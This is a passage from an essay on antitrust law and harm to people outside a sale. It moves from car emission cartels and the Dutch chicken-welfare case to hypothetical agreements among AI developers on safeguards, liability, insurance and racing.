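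The law against the first agreement protects competition, so people outside the sale benefit only incidentally, when competition pushes companies towards cleaner cars. When customers want something that harms other people, the same law protects companies' freedom to compete in supplying it.

There are still reasons to treat the two agreements differently. Carmakers who agreed to fit a $50 device could raise prices by $120, and buyers would have trouble telling how much of the increase was for the device. If a court forbids the agreement to fit the device, the legislature can still require it. An agreement to leave it out makes that harder, because lawmakers may never learn that the device works. This second argument is weaker when the legislature is slow or the harm is sudden. Smog builds up over years, which gives a government time to act, but a cyberattack on a hospital may be over in a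 day.

### An agreement to hold down AI safeguards

If the leading AI developers agreed not to make their models better at refusing to help with cyberattacks than the law required, their agreement would closely resemble the AdBlue agreement. They might do this to save money, or because each feared that a rival with stronger safeguards would win government contracts and prompt stricter rules. The European Commission could treat the agreement as a limit on technical development, without having to count attacks or show that any customer was worse off.

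The developers might answer that safeguards against attacks on strangers, unlike AdBlue tanks, don't matter to their customers. That seems unlikely to work, since the Commission found that the carmakers had also restricted competition on cleaning beyond the legal minimum. A more serious difficulty for a case against the developers is that AI law, unlike emission standards, may not set a number to exceed. Without one, it would be harder to show that the developers had agreed on a ceiling. An email in which one developer asked another to weaken a safeguard would help to show such an agreement.

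The developers could also agree to keep their test results private. In the recycling case, carmakers broke the law by agreeing not to advertise figures that were better than the minimum. An agreement not to advertise how rarely models help with chemical weapons would be similar. Gray Swan publishes such rates for dozens of models whatever the developers want, so the agreement might have little effect. It would still be illegal in Europe, and in the United States it would resemble the dentists' refusal to send x-rays.

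American law is less clear about the agreement on the safeguards themselves, because the smog case ended without a ruling. Some customers, such as the security company that preferred Mythos to Fable, would be better off with weaker safeguards, and developers could say their agreement gave those customers what they wanted. As with the smog device, a court should ask why the developers needed an agreement to do that, when Anthropic already offers Mythos without one.

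The Justice Department could sue over the agreement without having suffered any loss. Subscribers could sue if the safeguard also protected them, as resistance to prompt injection does, and if they could show what they had lost. A company that sells filters for detecting misuse could also sue if the agreement had reduced its sales, because its position would be like that of the inventor of a smog device.

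A hospital that lost millions to an attack would be in the same position as the farmers. Subscribing to one of the models would probably not help its case, because the attack would have done the same damage whether or not it subscribed. Its loss would come from what someone else did with a model, not from paying too much for its own. It might have other claims against the developer, such as negligence, but antitrust law would offer it no damages and perhaps no injunction.

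The European rule would also apply to developers who agreed to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safeguards could catch up, as the plaintiffs in the AI slowdown case allege. Such an agreement would also limit technical development, so the Commission could start from the same presumption against these developers as against those who agreed to hold safeguards down. The developers would then have to show that the benefits of the slowdown justified it, and their success would depend largely on whose benefits counted.

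## The Dutch chicken welfare agreement

EU law can exempt an agreement between rivals if consumers gain enough from it. To exempt an agreement to slow AI development, an authority would have to put a value on safety, including the safety of people who never use the product. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority published a similar calculation for chicken welfare, which it valued by asking consumers what they would pay to improve it.

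### The plan and the exemption

In February 2013 Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed on a minimum standard called the Chicken of Tomorrow. From 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met it. The birds would be a slower-growing breed, live for 45 days instead of 40, and be kept 19 to a square metre instead of 21. The plan also included more straw, longer nights, fewer antibiotics and less pollution.

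The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) had issued guidance on sustainability agreements in 2014, and it analyzed the plan to show companies how the guidance worked. It found that the plan restricted competition. The participating supermarkets sold about 95 per cent of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, so anyone who still wanted ordinary chicken would have had to buy it from a butcher, a market stall or a small shop outside the agreement.

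Under Dutch and EU law, such an agreement is still legal if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave enough competition in the market. The ACM focused mostly on whether consumers valued the improvements at more than they would have to pay for them.

It concluded that they did not. This view was informal and not binding, as the economics minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2015), a record of parliamentary questions. The minister would have liked the plan to be possible, but the companies shelved it.

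### Pricing a chicken's welfare

This conclusion is based on a survey of 1,603 members of an online panel, which Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014) report in *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'*. Each respondent read a short text about chicken farming and then made 15 choices between two kinds of chicken, with the option of buying neither. The chickens differed in price, lifespan, living space, outdoor access and how reliably the slaughterhouse stunned them. They also differed in how many other people bought them and who monitored their welfare.

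A statistical model then estimated a coefficient, β, for each feature, showing how strongly it affected people's choices. Willingness to pay for a feature is

−β(feature) / β(price)

Outdoor access had a coefficient of 0.625 and price had a coefficient of −0.284, so outdoor access was worth about €2.20 per 500 grams of fillet. By the same method, each extra day of life was worth 2.3 cents, and having one fewer chicken per square metre was worth 11.2 cents. The Chicken of Tomorrow offered five more days and two fewer chickens per square metre, which together were worth 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents per kilo.

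Mulder and colleagues estimated how much ammonia and fine dust the plan would prevent and valued it at standard prices, about €13 per kilo of ammonia and €45 per kilo of dust, instead of asking respondents about pollution. This added 14 cents per kilo of fillet to the benefits. They added nothing for public health, because farmers had already cut antibiotic use below the plan's target. The benefits totalled 82 cents per kilo against an added cost of €1.46, so consumers would lose 64 cents on every kilo.

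Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* describes the whole 82 cents as what consumers are willing to pay, but only 68 cents of it came from the survey. The price for dust reflects damage to human health, ecosystems, crops and buildings, whoever bears it. The ACM therefore counted harm to neighbours' lungs without asking chicken buyers whether they cared about it, but had no such price for harm to chickens.

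Mulder and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating the value of animal welfare. All four gave a loss:

| Method | Animal welfare, per kilo | All benefits | Net effect after €1.46 in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between chickens, "neither" allowed | €0.68 | €0.82 | −€0.64 |
| Choice between chickens, "neither" not allowed | €0.92 | €1.06 | −€0.40 |
| Direct question, all answers | €0.25 | €0.39 | −€1.07 |
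| Direct question, leaving out answers of zero | €0.77 | €0.91 | −€0.55 |

The cost figure is more doubtful. Peter van Horne, the economist who calculated it, objected in Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen* that €1.46 was the cost to supermarkets, which might not pass all of it on to shoppers. By the ACM's figures, shoppers would have gained if supermarkets had passed on less than 56 per cent of that cost.

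Van Horne also objected that the calculation assigned the whole cost to fillet, which makes up only 16 per cent of a live chicken's weight. Each kilo of fillet comes with about 3.4 kilos of legs, wings and other parts, including bone. If shoppers had also valued better welfare at about 19 cents per kilo of those parts, the plan would have broken even. Nobody asked shoppers how much they valued it on those parts, and Dutch shoppers may not buy all of them. All four negative results use the same cost, so the ACM's conclusion is less secure than their number suggests.

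### The chicken is not a buyer

The chickens' welfare entered the calculation only to the extent that buyers cared about it. Mulder and colleagues included lifespan and living space in the survey because both are very important to a chicken's welfare, but respondents cared much more about outdoor access and reliable stunning. They would pay €3.17 per 500 grams to be sure that the slaughterhouse stunned the bird fully, about nine times what they would pay for all of the plan's welfare improvements. These priorities might not match the chicken's own interests, since crowding affects its whole life and stunning affects only the end.

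The low figure did not reflect indifference alone. Over half of ordinary chickens had moderate to severe trouble moving, and about a third had wounds on their feet, hocks or breasts. Experts expected the Chicken of Tomorrow to have as many of these problems or slightly fewer. So the plan may also have helped the chickens too little to justify its cost, although the calculation was not designed to measure this. Even if the experts had expected the plan to end the pain completely, the result would have changed only if respondents had known this and been willing to pay for it.

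### What the supermarkets did without the agreement

The ACM also doubted that the supermarkets needed an agreement. The supermarkets had argued that the first to raise its welfare standards would lose customers to cheaper rivals, but the ACM replied that they were already competing on animal welfare, for example by selling chicken with the Dutch animal protection society's Better Life label. Wolters Kluwer found this unconvincing, because labelled chicken was a niche product and a supermarket that dropped its cheapest chicken could still lose many customers.

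The ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020) reports that all the Dutch supermarket chains replaced ordinary chicken anyway during 2016 and 2017, each with its own variant. By 2020 nearly all fresh supermarket chicken exceeded the abandoned standard. Jumbo's basic chickens, for instance, lived for 49 days with 13.5 birds per square metre. The share of fresh chicken sales with a Better Life or organic label rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 21 per cent in 2018.

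In 2019 fillet with one Better Life star cost €2.36 more per kilo than unlabelled fillet. Some shoppers were therefore paying more than the €1.46 that the ACM had thought too much for the Chicken of Tomorrow, though they were also getting a larger improvement. The ACM called the original plan "a bad deal for chickens and consumers" in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*.

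The ACM acknowledged that it could not tell how chickens would have fared if it had approved the plan, and that progress might have been faster. It also did not know whether the supermarkets had acted independently, since they might have kept to the spirit of the agreement. That possibility is hard to dismiss because every chain made a similar change within two years. The improvement was also limited to chicken sold in supermarkets. About two-thirds of Dutch broilers went to export or catering, and these still came from fast-growing breeds.

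Most of the change came from supermarkets' decisions rather than shoppers choosing a label. In 2018 four-fifths of fresh chicken still had no welfare label, but it was better than before because the chains had stopped selling the cheapest kind. According to Resource's *Ban on cut price chicken may lead to successful food transition* (2021), labelled chicken has only 5 to 10 per cent of the market in countries where shops also sell ordinary chicken. Dutch supermarkets were by then planning to sell only labelled chicken.

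### Three kinds of benefit

In June 2023 the European Commission adopted new Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a chapter on sustainability agreements. Animal welfare is one of the aims it covers. The guidelines divide the benefits to consumers into three kinds:

1. Individual use value comes from using the product. Vegetables grown with organic fertilizer, for example, may taste better.
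2. Individual non-use value comes from knowing how a purchase affects others. Someone may pay more for a washing liquid that pollutes water less, even if it cleans no better.
3. Collective benefits go to a wider group of people, whether or not individual buyers care about them. Cleaner fuel improves the air for everyone nearby.

Collective benefits count only as far as they reach the buyers. The buyers must substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or be part of that group, and their own share of the benefit must be large enough to make up for the harm the agreement does them. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so an agreement on cleaner fuel can pass this test. Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton don't benefit from cleaner water where the cotton grows. They may still care about the people who live there, but that is non-use value, and the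 companies need evidence of it.

In these terms, the 68 cents for animal welfare was non-use value and the 14 cents for pollution was a collective benefit, although the ACM did not calculate how much of the pollution benefit went to people who bought chicken. Chickens are not among the buyers, so improvements in their own welfare never count as a collective benefit.

The UK's CMA is more generous about climate change. Its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023 lets companies count the climate benefits to all UK consumers, including those who never buy the product. If furniture makers agreed to use a cleaner but more expensive glue, they could weigh the climate benefit to the whole country against the higher price their customers paid. For other environmental benefits, such as cleaner rivers, the CMA looks mainly at what buyers gain.

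The CMA justifies the exception by the scale and urgency of climate change, and expects the benefits to be in line with established climate targets. The exception would have done little to help the Chicken of Tomorrow plan, because it could have covered only the plan's promise of a smaller carbon footprint.

### Objections to asking people what they would pay

People tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. Mulder and Zomer's *Dutch Consumers' Willingness to Pay for Broiler Welfare* (2017) reports that 87.5 per cent of respondents valued better-treated chicken at more than the difference in price. Yet labelled chicken made up only 11 per cent of fresh chicken sales in the year of the survey.

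The ACM blamed the market for failing to explain the benefits to shoppers. That is possible, since the respondents had just read about wounds and leg problems, while shoppers see only a packet. But the answers also depended on how the question was asked. In the choice experiment, respondents would pay about €12 more per kilo for one-star chicken than for ordinary chicken, but when Mulder and colleagues asked the same people directly, the average was only €1.72. Shops charged about €3 more, so the direct answers fit the low sales much better.

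Mulder and colleagues defended the choice experiment by arguing that any exaggeration was probably systematic and would cancel out when they compared two chickens. But the €12 is such a comparison, so exaggeration doesn't always cancel out. A better defence of the ACM is that exaggeration strengthens its conclusion. If consumers say they would pay 68 cents but would really pay less, the plan was even worse for them. An authority that approved an agreement on the basis of such a survey could not use this defence.

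Purchases may also understate what people want. NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reported a poll in which 65 per cent of Dutch people supported the agreements on chicken. An environmental group had commissioned the poll, and saying yes cost respondents nothing. But someone can sensibly buy cheap chicken and still support a rule that makes everyone, themselves included, pay for better chicken, because one shopper's purchase makes almost no difference to chickens while a rule affects millions of them.

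Survey respondents would pay 75 cents more per 500 grams for a chicken if many other people bought the same kind, and Mulder and Zomer take this as a sign that consumers face a public-good dilemma. The premium didn't affect the ACM's result. The ACM assumed that many people would buy the new chicken, just as many already bought the ordinary one, so the 75 cents appeared on both sides of the comparison and cancelled out.

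*Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms* (Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas, 2022) reanalyzes the data and argues that an agreement can change what people regard as acceptable. Respondents valued 500 grams of chicken with none of the better features at €6.16 if many people bought it, but only €4.20 if few did. When everyone else switches to better chicken, buying the old kind becomes embarrassing, and people will pay a larger premium to avoid it. A single company might be unable to bring about that change, which would give it a reason to cooperate with its rivals.

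Adding the 75 cents per 500 grams could reverse the ACM's result, since it raises the benefits from 82 cents to €2.32 per kilo, well above the cost. However, the premium has grown only because the old chicken has become less attractive. A shopper who was content with ordinary chicken in 2013 and buys the new kind in 2020 still gains only 82 cents per kilo and pays €1.46 more. Inderst and colleagues accept that the same person can have several equally genuine valuations. They would choose among these valuations by looking to the wider legal order, and EU law gives sustainability great importance.

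The Horizontal Guidelines accept surveys as evidence but warn that people may not buy what they say they would. They advise giving respondents enough context, which may include what other people are likely to do. This makes the answers better informed but gives whoever designs the survey more influence over the result.

Rare disasters are even harder to value this way. Respondents can at least imagine 19 chickens in a square metre instead of 21. Few could say how much more they would pay to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 than to cut it to 1 in 20,000. The larger cut prevents 1.8 times as much expected harm, but both leave a risk that sounds tiny.

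The ACM's treatment of pollution suggests a way around this. It estimated how much pollution the plan would prevent and applied a standard price, without asking people how much they valued clean air. An authority could do the same with an estimate of how many deaths a safeguard would prevent. That estimate would be harder to make, because engineers can measure the ammonia coming out of a barn, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to show how often they happen.

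### A filter against help with biological weapons

Suppose the leading AI developers agree to install a filter that blocks help with making biological weapons. The filter also blocks some harmless questions from students and researchers, which costs the average subscriber €2 a year.

The filter has almost no use value, because very few subscribers would ask the questions it is meant to block. It may have some non-use value if subscribers care about other people's safety. Nobody can say how much without asking them, and there is little evidence of what AI buyers would pay even for their own safety.

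Collective benefits are more promising. A pandemic could reach anyone, so the people the filter protects include every subscriber. This is closer to clean air than to cotton growing. A safeguard against fraud in a country where the developers don't sell their models would be more like cotton growing, and could count only through non-use value.

But the subscribers' own share must also be large enough. Suppose the filter reduces each person's expected loss from an attack by 50 cents a year, whether or not they subscribe. Subscribers are then €1.50 short, so the agreement passes only if they value other people's protection at that much or more. The developers couldn't simply add a survey result to the 50 cents, because respondents' answers might already include their own protection.

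The 50-cent figure would depend on an expert's estimate of a very small probability, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The subscribers' own protection would be enough for the filter to pass if the figure were €5, but the result would depend almost entirely on the survey if it were 5 cents. The UK's exception would not help, because a biological attack has nothing to do with the climate, although the CMA's reasons for making the exception could apply to both.

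The developers would have a stronger argument than the supermarkets that an agreement is necessary. When Jumbo gave its chickens more space, those chickens were better off whatever other supermarkets did. But a terrorist blocked by one developer's filter can try another developer's model. The Dutch experience therefore gives little reason to expect that developers could achieve separately what they would achieve through an agreement.

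## Counting harm to people who do not use the product

The filter against biological weapons would protect everyone, but under EU law that protection counts only to the extent that it protects the product's buyers. Other authorities and courts have faced similar problems. The table compares who was at risk in each case and what happened to the safety or privacy argument.

| Case | People at risk | Did buyers value the protection? | Use of safety or privacy | Result |
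|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google/DoubleClick (US, 2007) | People tracked across websites | The paying customers stood to gain from more data | Theory of harm | FTC closed the investigation |
| Microsoft/LinkedIn (EU, 2016) | Users | Yes, according to the Commission | Theory of harm | Approval, with commitments that set no privacy standard |
| Facebook (Germany, 2019) | Users | The authority did not need to measure it | Theory of harm | Ban on making the extra data collection compulsory |
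| Engineers (US, 1978) | Clients and the public | Some clients may have | Defence | Court refused to consider it |
| Epic v. Apple (US, 2021–23) | iPhone users | Yes, in Apple's surveys | Defence | Courts accepted it |
| AI slowdown lawsuit (US, 2026) | Subscribers and the public | Unknown | Likely defence | Pending |
| Smog devices (US, 1969) | The public | Private buyers hardly, but some governments might have | Theory of harm | Settlement |
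| AdBlue (EU, 2021) | The public | The Commission did not measure it | Theory of harm | Fines of about €875 million |
| Car recycling (EU and UK, 2025) | The public | Little, though carmakers feared competing on it | Theory of harm | Fines of about €458 million and £77.7 million |
| Chicken of Tomorrow (Netherlands, 2015) | Chickens, and people exposed to pollution | Yes, but at less than the cost | Defence | Authority gave a negative informal view |

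Apple's defence is the only one in the table that has succeeded, and it relied on protection that Apple's customers wanted. No defendant has won by showing that it protected people other than its customers. The Dutch supermarkets came closest, with 14 cents a kilo for cleaner air, but fell short.

Authorities cared much less about who benefited from a protection when they were challenging an agreement to limit it, as in the exhaust and recycling cases. But this helps outsiders only when rivals have made an agreement that an authority can challenge. It did not help the people DoubleClick tracked, because the FTC was reviewing a merger and had to predict its effects.

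Ten cases from several legal systems can't establish a rule. Apple also acted alone, unlike the engineers, which may explain its success just as well as its customers' preferences do. The engineers lost even though they argued that their clients would get better designs too. Value to buyers therefore looks necessary for a safety defence, at least in the United States, but it isn't sufficient.

### An invented example

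In a hypothetical example, a safeguard for an AI model costs $2 a month per subscriber, and the developer adds the whole cost to the price. The safeguard prevents errors that would have cost the subscriber 50 cents. It also makes the model less useful to criminals, which reduces expected harm to the whole population, including subscribers, by $5 per subscription.

A subscriber who can buy the model with or without the safeguard will choose to do without it, saving $2 and losing 50 cents. If the developers agree to include it anyway, or a law requires it, each subscriber is $1.50 a month worse off. A court that ignores outsiders would record that $1.50 as a fall in consumer surplus. An economist who counted everyone would get

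0.50 + 5 − 2 = 3.50

and conclude that society gains $3.50 a month from each subscription.

The two methods would also give different results for a merger. Suppose a rival buys a developer that includes the safeguard, then removes it. Subscribers each pay $2 less and lose 50 cents of benefit, so the merger appears to leave them $1.50 better off, although it makes society $3.50 worse off.

Both calculations leave something out, because subscribers are members of the public too. Let φ be the share of the $5 that reaches them in that capacity. As a group, they are no worse off with the safeguard if

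0.50 + 5φ ≥ 2

which means that φ must be at least 0.30. If subscribers would suffer 30 per cent or more of the harm, the safeguard pays for itself without anyone counting outsiders.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about 14.5 per cent of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. If the harm fell evenly on everyone in the world, these users would get back about 72 cents of the $5. Adding the 50 cents makes $1.22, which is still 78 cents short. Many of these users have free versions, so a market limited to paying subscribers would include an even smaller share of the population. An agreement among several developers would cover more people, but the developers would need about 2.5 billion users in total to reach 30 per cent.

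The answer can be different in a national market. In a country of 100 million people where 40 million subscribe, φ is 0.40 if the safeguard prevents fraud that would stay within the country. Each subscriber then gets back $2 of the $5, for a total benefit of $2.50, and gains 50 cents overall. But if the safeguard prevents a pandemic that would strike the whole world equally, each of the same 40 million subscribers gets back about 2 cents of the $5 and loses $1.48 overall. The result depends on both the size of the market and the reach of the harm, so a lawyer could change it by disputing either.

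Share of the population is only a first approximation of φ, which is a share of the harm. Companies with large computer systems have more to lose from cyberattacks and may also be more likely to subscribe to AI models. If so, subscribers' share of the harm could be well above their share of the population.

The overlap doesn't help a small group of victims who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets people create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. If few of the victims subscribe, φ is close to zero, however badly the images hurt them.

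### What one purchase reveals

In the national example, all 40 million subscribers are better off if everyone has the safeguard, yet each would choose to do without it. A subscriber who drops it saves $1.50 after allowing for the extra errors. The added risk to the public costs $5, but it is spread over 100 million people, so the subscriber's own share is five millionths of a cent. The other subscribers' safeguards continue to protect the one who drops it.

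If everyone reasons this way, nobody has the safeguard, and each subscriber is 50 cents worse off than if everyone had it. Economists call this free riding. The messaging users who uploaded their address books were in the same position.

An economist who watched these people shop would conclude that they valued the safeguard at 50 cents. That is a correct estimate of what it is worth to add the safeguard to one subscription, but it leaves out the other $2 that each subscriber receives because everyone else has the safeguard too. An experiment in which people choose between two subscriptions would also leave it out. To measure the $2, the economist would have to ask people how much they would pay for a rule that bound all subscribers, and their answers would be as hard to trust as the Dutch shoppers' were.

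This limits how a plaintiff can use the overlap. No customer would have paid for the $2, so developers never competed to supply it, and a merger that ends their rivalry doesn't take it away. A defendant could make more use of the overlap, since an agreement that covers all the subscribers is one way to provide the $2.

### Concern for others

Some buyers would pay to protect strangers, and EU law counts the value they place on that protection as non-use value. Suppose a subscriber considers a dollar of harm to someone else as bad as losing 30 cents. Preventing the $5 of harm is then worth $1.50 to them, just enough to make the safeguard worth buying.

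The threshold is again 30 per cent, but this time individual purchases can reflect the value. A selfish subscriber ignores the $5 because almost all of it benefits other people. A generous subscriber counts the whole $5, knowing that their own purchase prevents that much harm whatever other subscribers do.

That reasoning fails if a criminal who can't use one subscription takes out another. The generous subscriber has then spent $2 and protected nobody, and would do better to give the money to charity. The reasoning also assumes that subscribers know about the harm and believe that the safeguard works. Subscribers who care about others will probably pay more to prevent a vivid, local danger than a remote one, even if the remote one is worse.

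### Liability

A court can make the developer pay for harm to outsiders. If the developer must compensate them in full, it expects to pay out $5 more per subscription without the safeguard, and it raises the price by that amount. The safeguard adds only $2 to the price, so subscribers pay $3 less for the safer version and also avoid 50 cents in errors. They prefer it by $3.50, which equals society's gain from it. A merger that led the developer to drop the safeguard would raise the price by $3, and an antitrust court could count that increase without a new theory of quality.

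Liability adds much less incentive to make a product safe when the victims are the buyers. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out the standard model. A subscriber who expects to lose $4 a month in deleted files will pay $4 less for the agent. If the law entitles them to compensation, they will pay the full price and the developer will pay them the $4. Either way the developer bears the cost, so it has the same reason to prevent deletions. This assumes subscribers can see how safe the agent is. If they can't, a developer who isn't liable has no reason to spend anything on safety in this model.

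Outsiders can't protect themselves by paying less, because they aren't paying anything. Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, add them to a model of competing firms. In simplified notation, a developer's full cost per subscription is

m(s) + b(s) + k · l(s)

where s is the level of safety, m is the cost of production, b is the expected harm to the subscriber, k is the number of outsiders whom each subscription puts at risk, and l is what the developer expects to pay in claims for each of them. The cost to society is

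m(s) + b(s) + k · [l(s) + u(s)]

where u is the expected loss for which an outsider gets no compensation. Victims may go uncompensated because a law caps damages or because it costs too much to sue. Safety reduces u, but the developer gains nothing from that reduction, so it stops improving safety too soon. If safety adds only to the cost of each unit, this happens however many firms there are and however similar their products.

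The result is less certain when safety requires investment up front, as AI testing does. Competing firms may then invest more than is socially useful to take sales from one another. A safer product also sells more, which can increase the total harm to outsiders. Suppose an improvement makes a model much more reliable for customers but reduces the fraud committed with each subscription by only 10 per cent. If subscriptions rise by 30 per cent, total fraud rises by 17 per cent.

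A business that uses an AI model can be liable for harm instead of the model's developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several businesses that use the same AI model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers unqualified legal advice. The businesses face penalties or reputational damage when such accidents happen. Competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. However, the company that supplies the model may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. Tsoy does not model catastrophic risks.

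Business users could therefore give the developer some reason to care about outsiders. This would work best for harms that a victim can trace to a particular business. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital does not care about being sued, and the hospital may never find out which model the criminal used.

### Losses too large to pay

In the first example, full liability put all $5 into the price. Liability can't do this if the harm would bankrupt the developer. Suppose the $5 is the expected cost of a rare catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, and the developer has $50 billion. The developer can pay for only 5 per cent of the damage, so preventing the catastrophe saves it an expected 25 cents. Adding the subscriber's 50 cents makes 75 cents, so it is no longer worth it for the developer to include the $2 safeguard.

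Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. A $50 billion disaster would already take everything it has, so one twenty times larger would cost it no more. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the owners also stand to lose the company's future profits. That loss gives them some further reason to be careful, but it doesn't grow with the number of victims.

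Insurance can help when a company could not pay for an accident itself but an insurer could. Suppose a small developer with $1 billion might cause an accident costing $10 billion. Without insurance, it would pay only a tenth of the damage, and so bear only 50 cents of the $5. If it had to insure against the whole amount, its annual premium would include the full expected loss. An insurer that could check for the safeguard would charge up to $5 less if the developer included it, so the developer would include it.

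The law would probably have to require such insurance, since a company gains little by insuring against claims it could never pay. The premium would also have to depend on the safeguard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, points out that US government programs for terrorism and nuclear accidents have charged essentially flat rates. A flat rate gives nobody a reason to be more careful. Private insurers can do better. Trout cites US car insurers, who jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars withstand crashes.

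Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly expects losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and considers larger disasters almost uninsurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), drawing on earlier work, lists a limit on the maximum loss as one condition for insurance. A disaster caused by AI may have no such limit. Insurers also find deliberate misuse hard to price or control.

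Insurance of $20 billion against the $1 trillion catastrophe would add only 10 cents of the $5 to the price. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the AI disasters people fear most. Liability and insurance therefore bring small and medium losses into the price much better than they do the largest ones.

### Legal conditions on sale

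A legislature can require the safeguard directly, so nobody has to predict what a victim will claim or whether the developer will survive to pay it. The rule can cover a $1 trillion catastrophe as easily as a stolen password if the legislature foresaw both.

In the example, a legal requirement still costs each subscriber a net $1.50, before counting their share of the public benefit. But it doesn't violate antitrust law, and developers still have a reason to compete to lower the cost of complying. If one of them can provide the safeguard for 40 cents instead of $2, its subscribers gain on net even without counting the public benefit.

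A requirement covers only what the law specifies, and only where that law applies. An attacker can use a model from another country or one released before the law took effect. Developers also have no reason to exceed the minimum to protect outsiders, unless they think it will bring them customers or influence the next law. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises investment in safety, but a very strict one could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

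### Where quality ends

These routes will still leave some harm to outsiders out of the buyer's account. The best argument for calling protection against that harm quality begins with buyers' own interests. A test meant to protect consumers should not mistake a loss to them for a gain. In the national example, a court that ignored the overlap would find that removing the safeguard made subscribers $1.50 better off, when it actually made them 50 cents worse off.

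The term "consumer welfare" leaves some room for a broader view. *The (False?) Choice* (2013) distinguishes two meanings: the welfare of purchasers in the affected market and the welfare of all consumers in society, which amounts to total welfare. Marina Lao, in the *CPI Antitrust Chronicle November 2019* (2019), argues that the standard can reach effects on people who aren't consumers. Weinstein (2026), in *Antitrust's Consumer Tradeoffs*, mentions a 2022 decision that blocked a merger of book publishers because it was likely to harm authors. Those authors didn't buy from the publishers, but they did sell to them, whereas someone who dies in a pandemic may have had no dealings with an AI company.

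Hammer (2000), in *Antitrust beyond Competition*, proposes a defence that would count outsiders openly. A defendant would have to show four things:

1. The restraint responds to an identifiable market failure.
2. It produces a net increase in total welfare.
3. It won't substantially impair later efforts to correct the failure.
4. No less restrictive course that antitrust law allows would achieve the same gain.

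The invented safeguard would meet the first two conditions. It might fail the third if the developers used their agreement to persuade Congress that no law was needed, and the fourth if one company could protect the public alone. Hammer acknowledged that most judges and scholars would reject the defence and that it would need testing in real cases.

One reply is that the overlap benefits buyers but isn't quality. The $2 comes from what other people have bought, and a subscriber would receive almost all of it with the worst model on the market, or with no model at all. American courts may refuse to count it because it is a benefit of the agreement, not of the product. Laura Alexander and Steven Salop, whom Weinstein cites, argue against counting any benefits outside the affected market.

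A second reply is that the same argument could be used to defend ordinary cartels. If oil companies fixed the price of petrol, people would drive less and breathe cleaner air. On a total welfare test, the companies could defend the cartel by pointing to the pollution it prevented. Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power Political Power and the Market for Bads*, asks whether tolerating concentration in harmful industries would encourage companies to create new or worse harms. He also asks whether it would give those companies more political power to stop the government from taxing the harm.

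A court could exclude the oil cartel by crediting only restraints that make each unit of the product less harmful. The safeguard would qualify, but a price increase wouldn't. An agreement to slow AI development would be harder to classify, since it might make the models safer or only delay them.

The opposing view is that harm to outsiders is an externality and belongs to other law. Its strongest argument is that a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster from evidence supplied by companies that profit from the agreement. *The Privacy-Antitrust Curse* (Colangelo, 2023) makes a similar objection to treating privacy as an antitrust concern. It argues that once authorities accept privacy as a reason to act against companies, companies can use it as an excuse for shutting out rivals, and authorities risk becoming regulators of the whole economy. The paper's publisher takes money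 from companies with interests on both sides of such disputes, but Apple's tracking rules show that the concern is real. Hovenkamp (2023) observes that antitrust analysts rarely measure welfare at all, and instead estimate changes in price or output, which can include quality. Judging a claim about strangers' safety would require courts to go well beyond those estimates.

The reply is that if catastrophic harm is left to other law, it may in practice go unaddressed, because other law is weakest for the largest harms. Liability is limited to what a company can pay, and insurance covers at most a few tens of billions of dollars. In June 2026 Felstead called legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

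Even a perfect liability rule might not be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human experts. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but each considers only its own share of the danger it adds. They also race because the first to succeed wins a larger share of the market. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 75 per cent under racing, and it falls to about 4 per cent under a common rule on research. The race for the market accounts for 65 per cent of that difference, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. If the probability under racing is 25 per cent instead, the share is 44 per cent.

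These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The common rule also maximizes the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out their customers and everyone else. Still, the figures suggest that charging each company for all the danger it creates would leave much of the problem in place, because the companies would still be competing to arrive first. That supports a common rule, but it does not make the protection part of what a subscriber buys, and it is the same argument the engineers lost with, that competition itself is dangerous.

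It is therefore more defensible to count safety for outsiders as quality only to the extent that an informed buyer would pay for it in their own purchase, whether out of concern for others or because someone would otherwise have to pay the victims. A court can count that part as a benefit of an agreement if the defendants prove its size. Weinstein would put a similar burden on defendants whenever a court has to weigh one group of consumers against another. Any other safety benefit to outsiders is an externality, and calling it quality would not help a court measure it or make a buyer want it.
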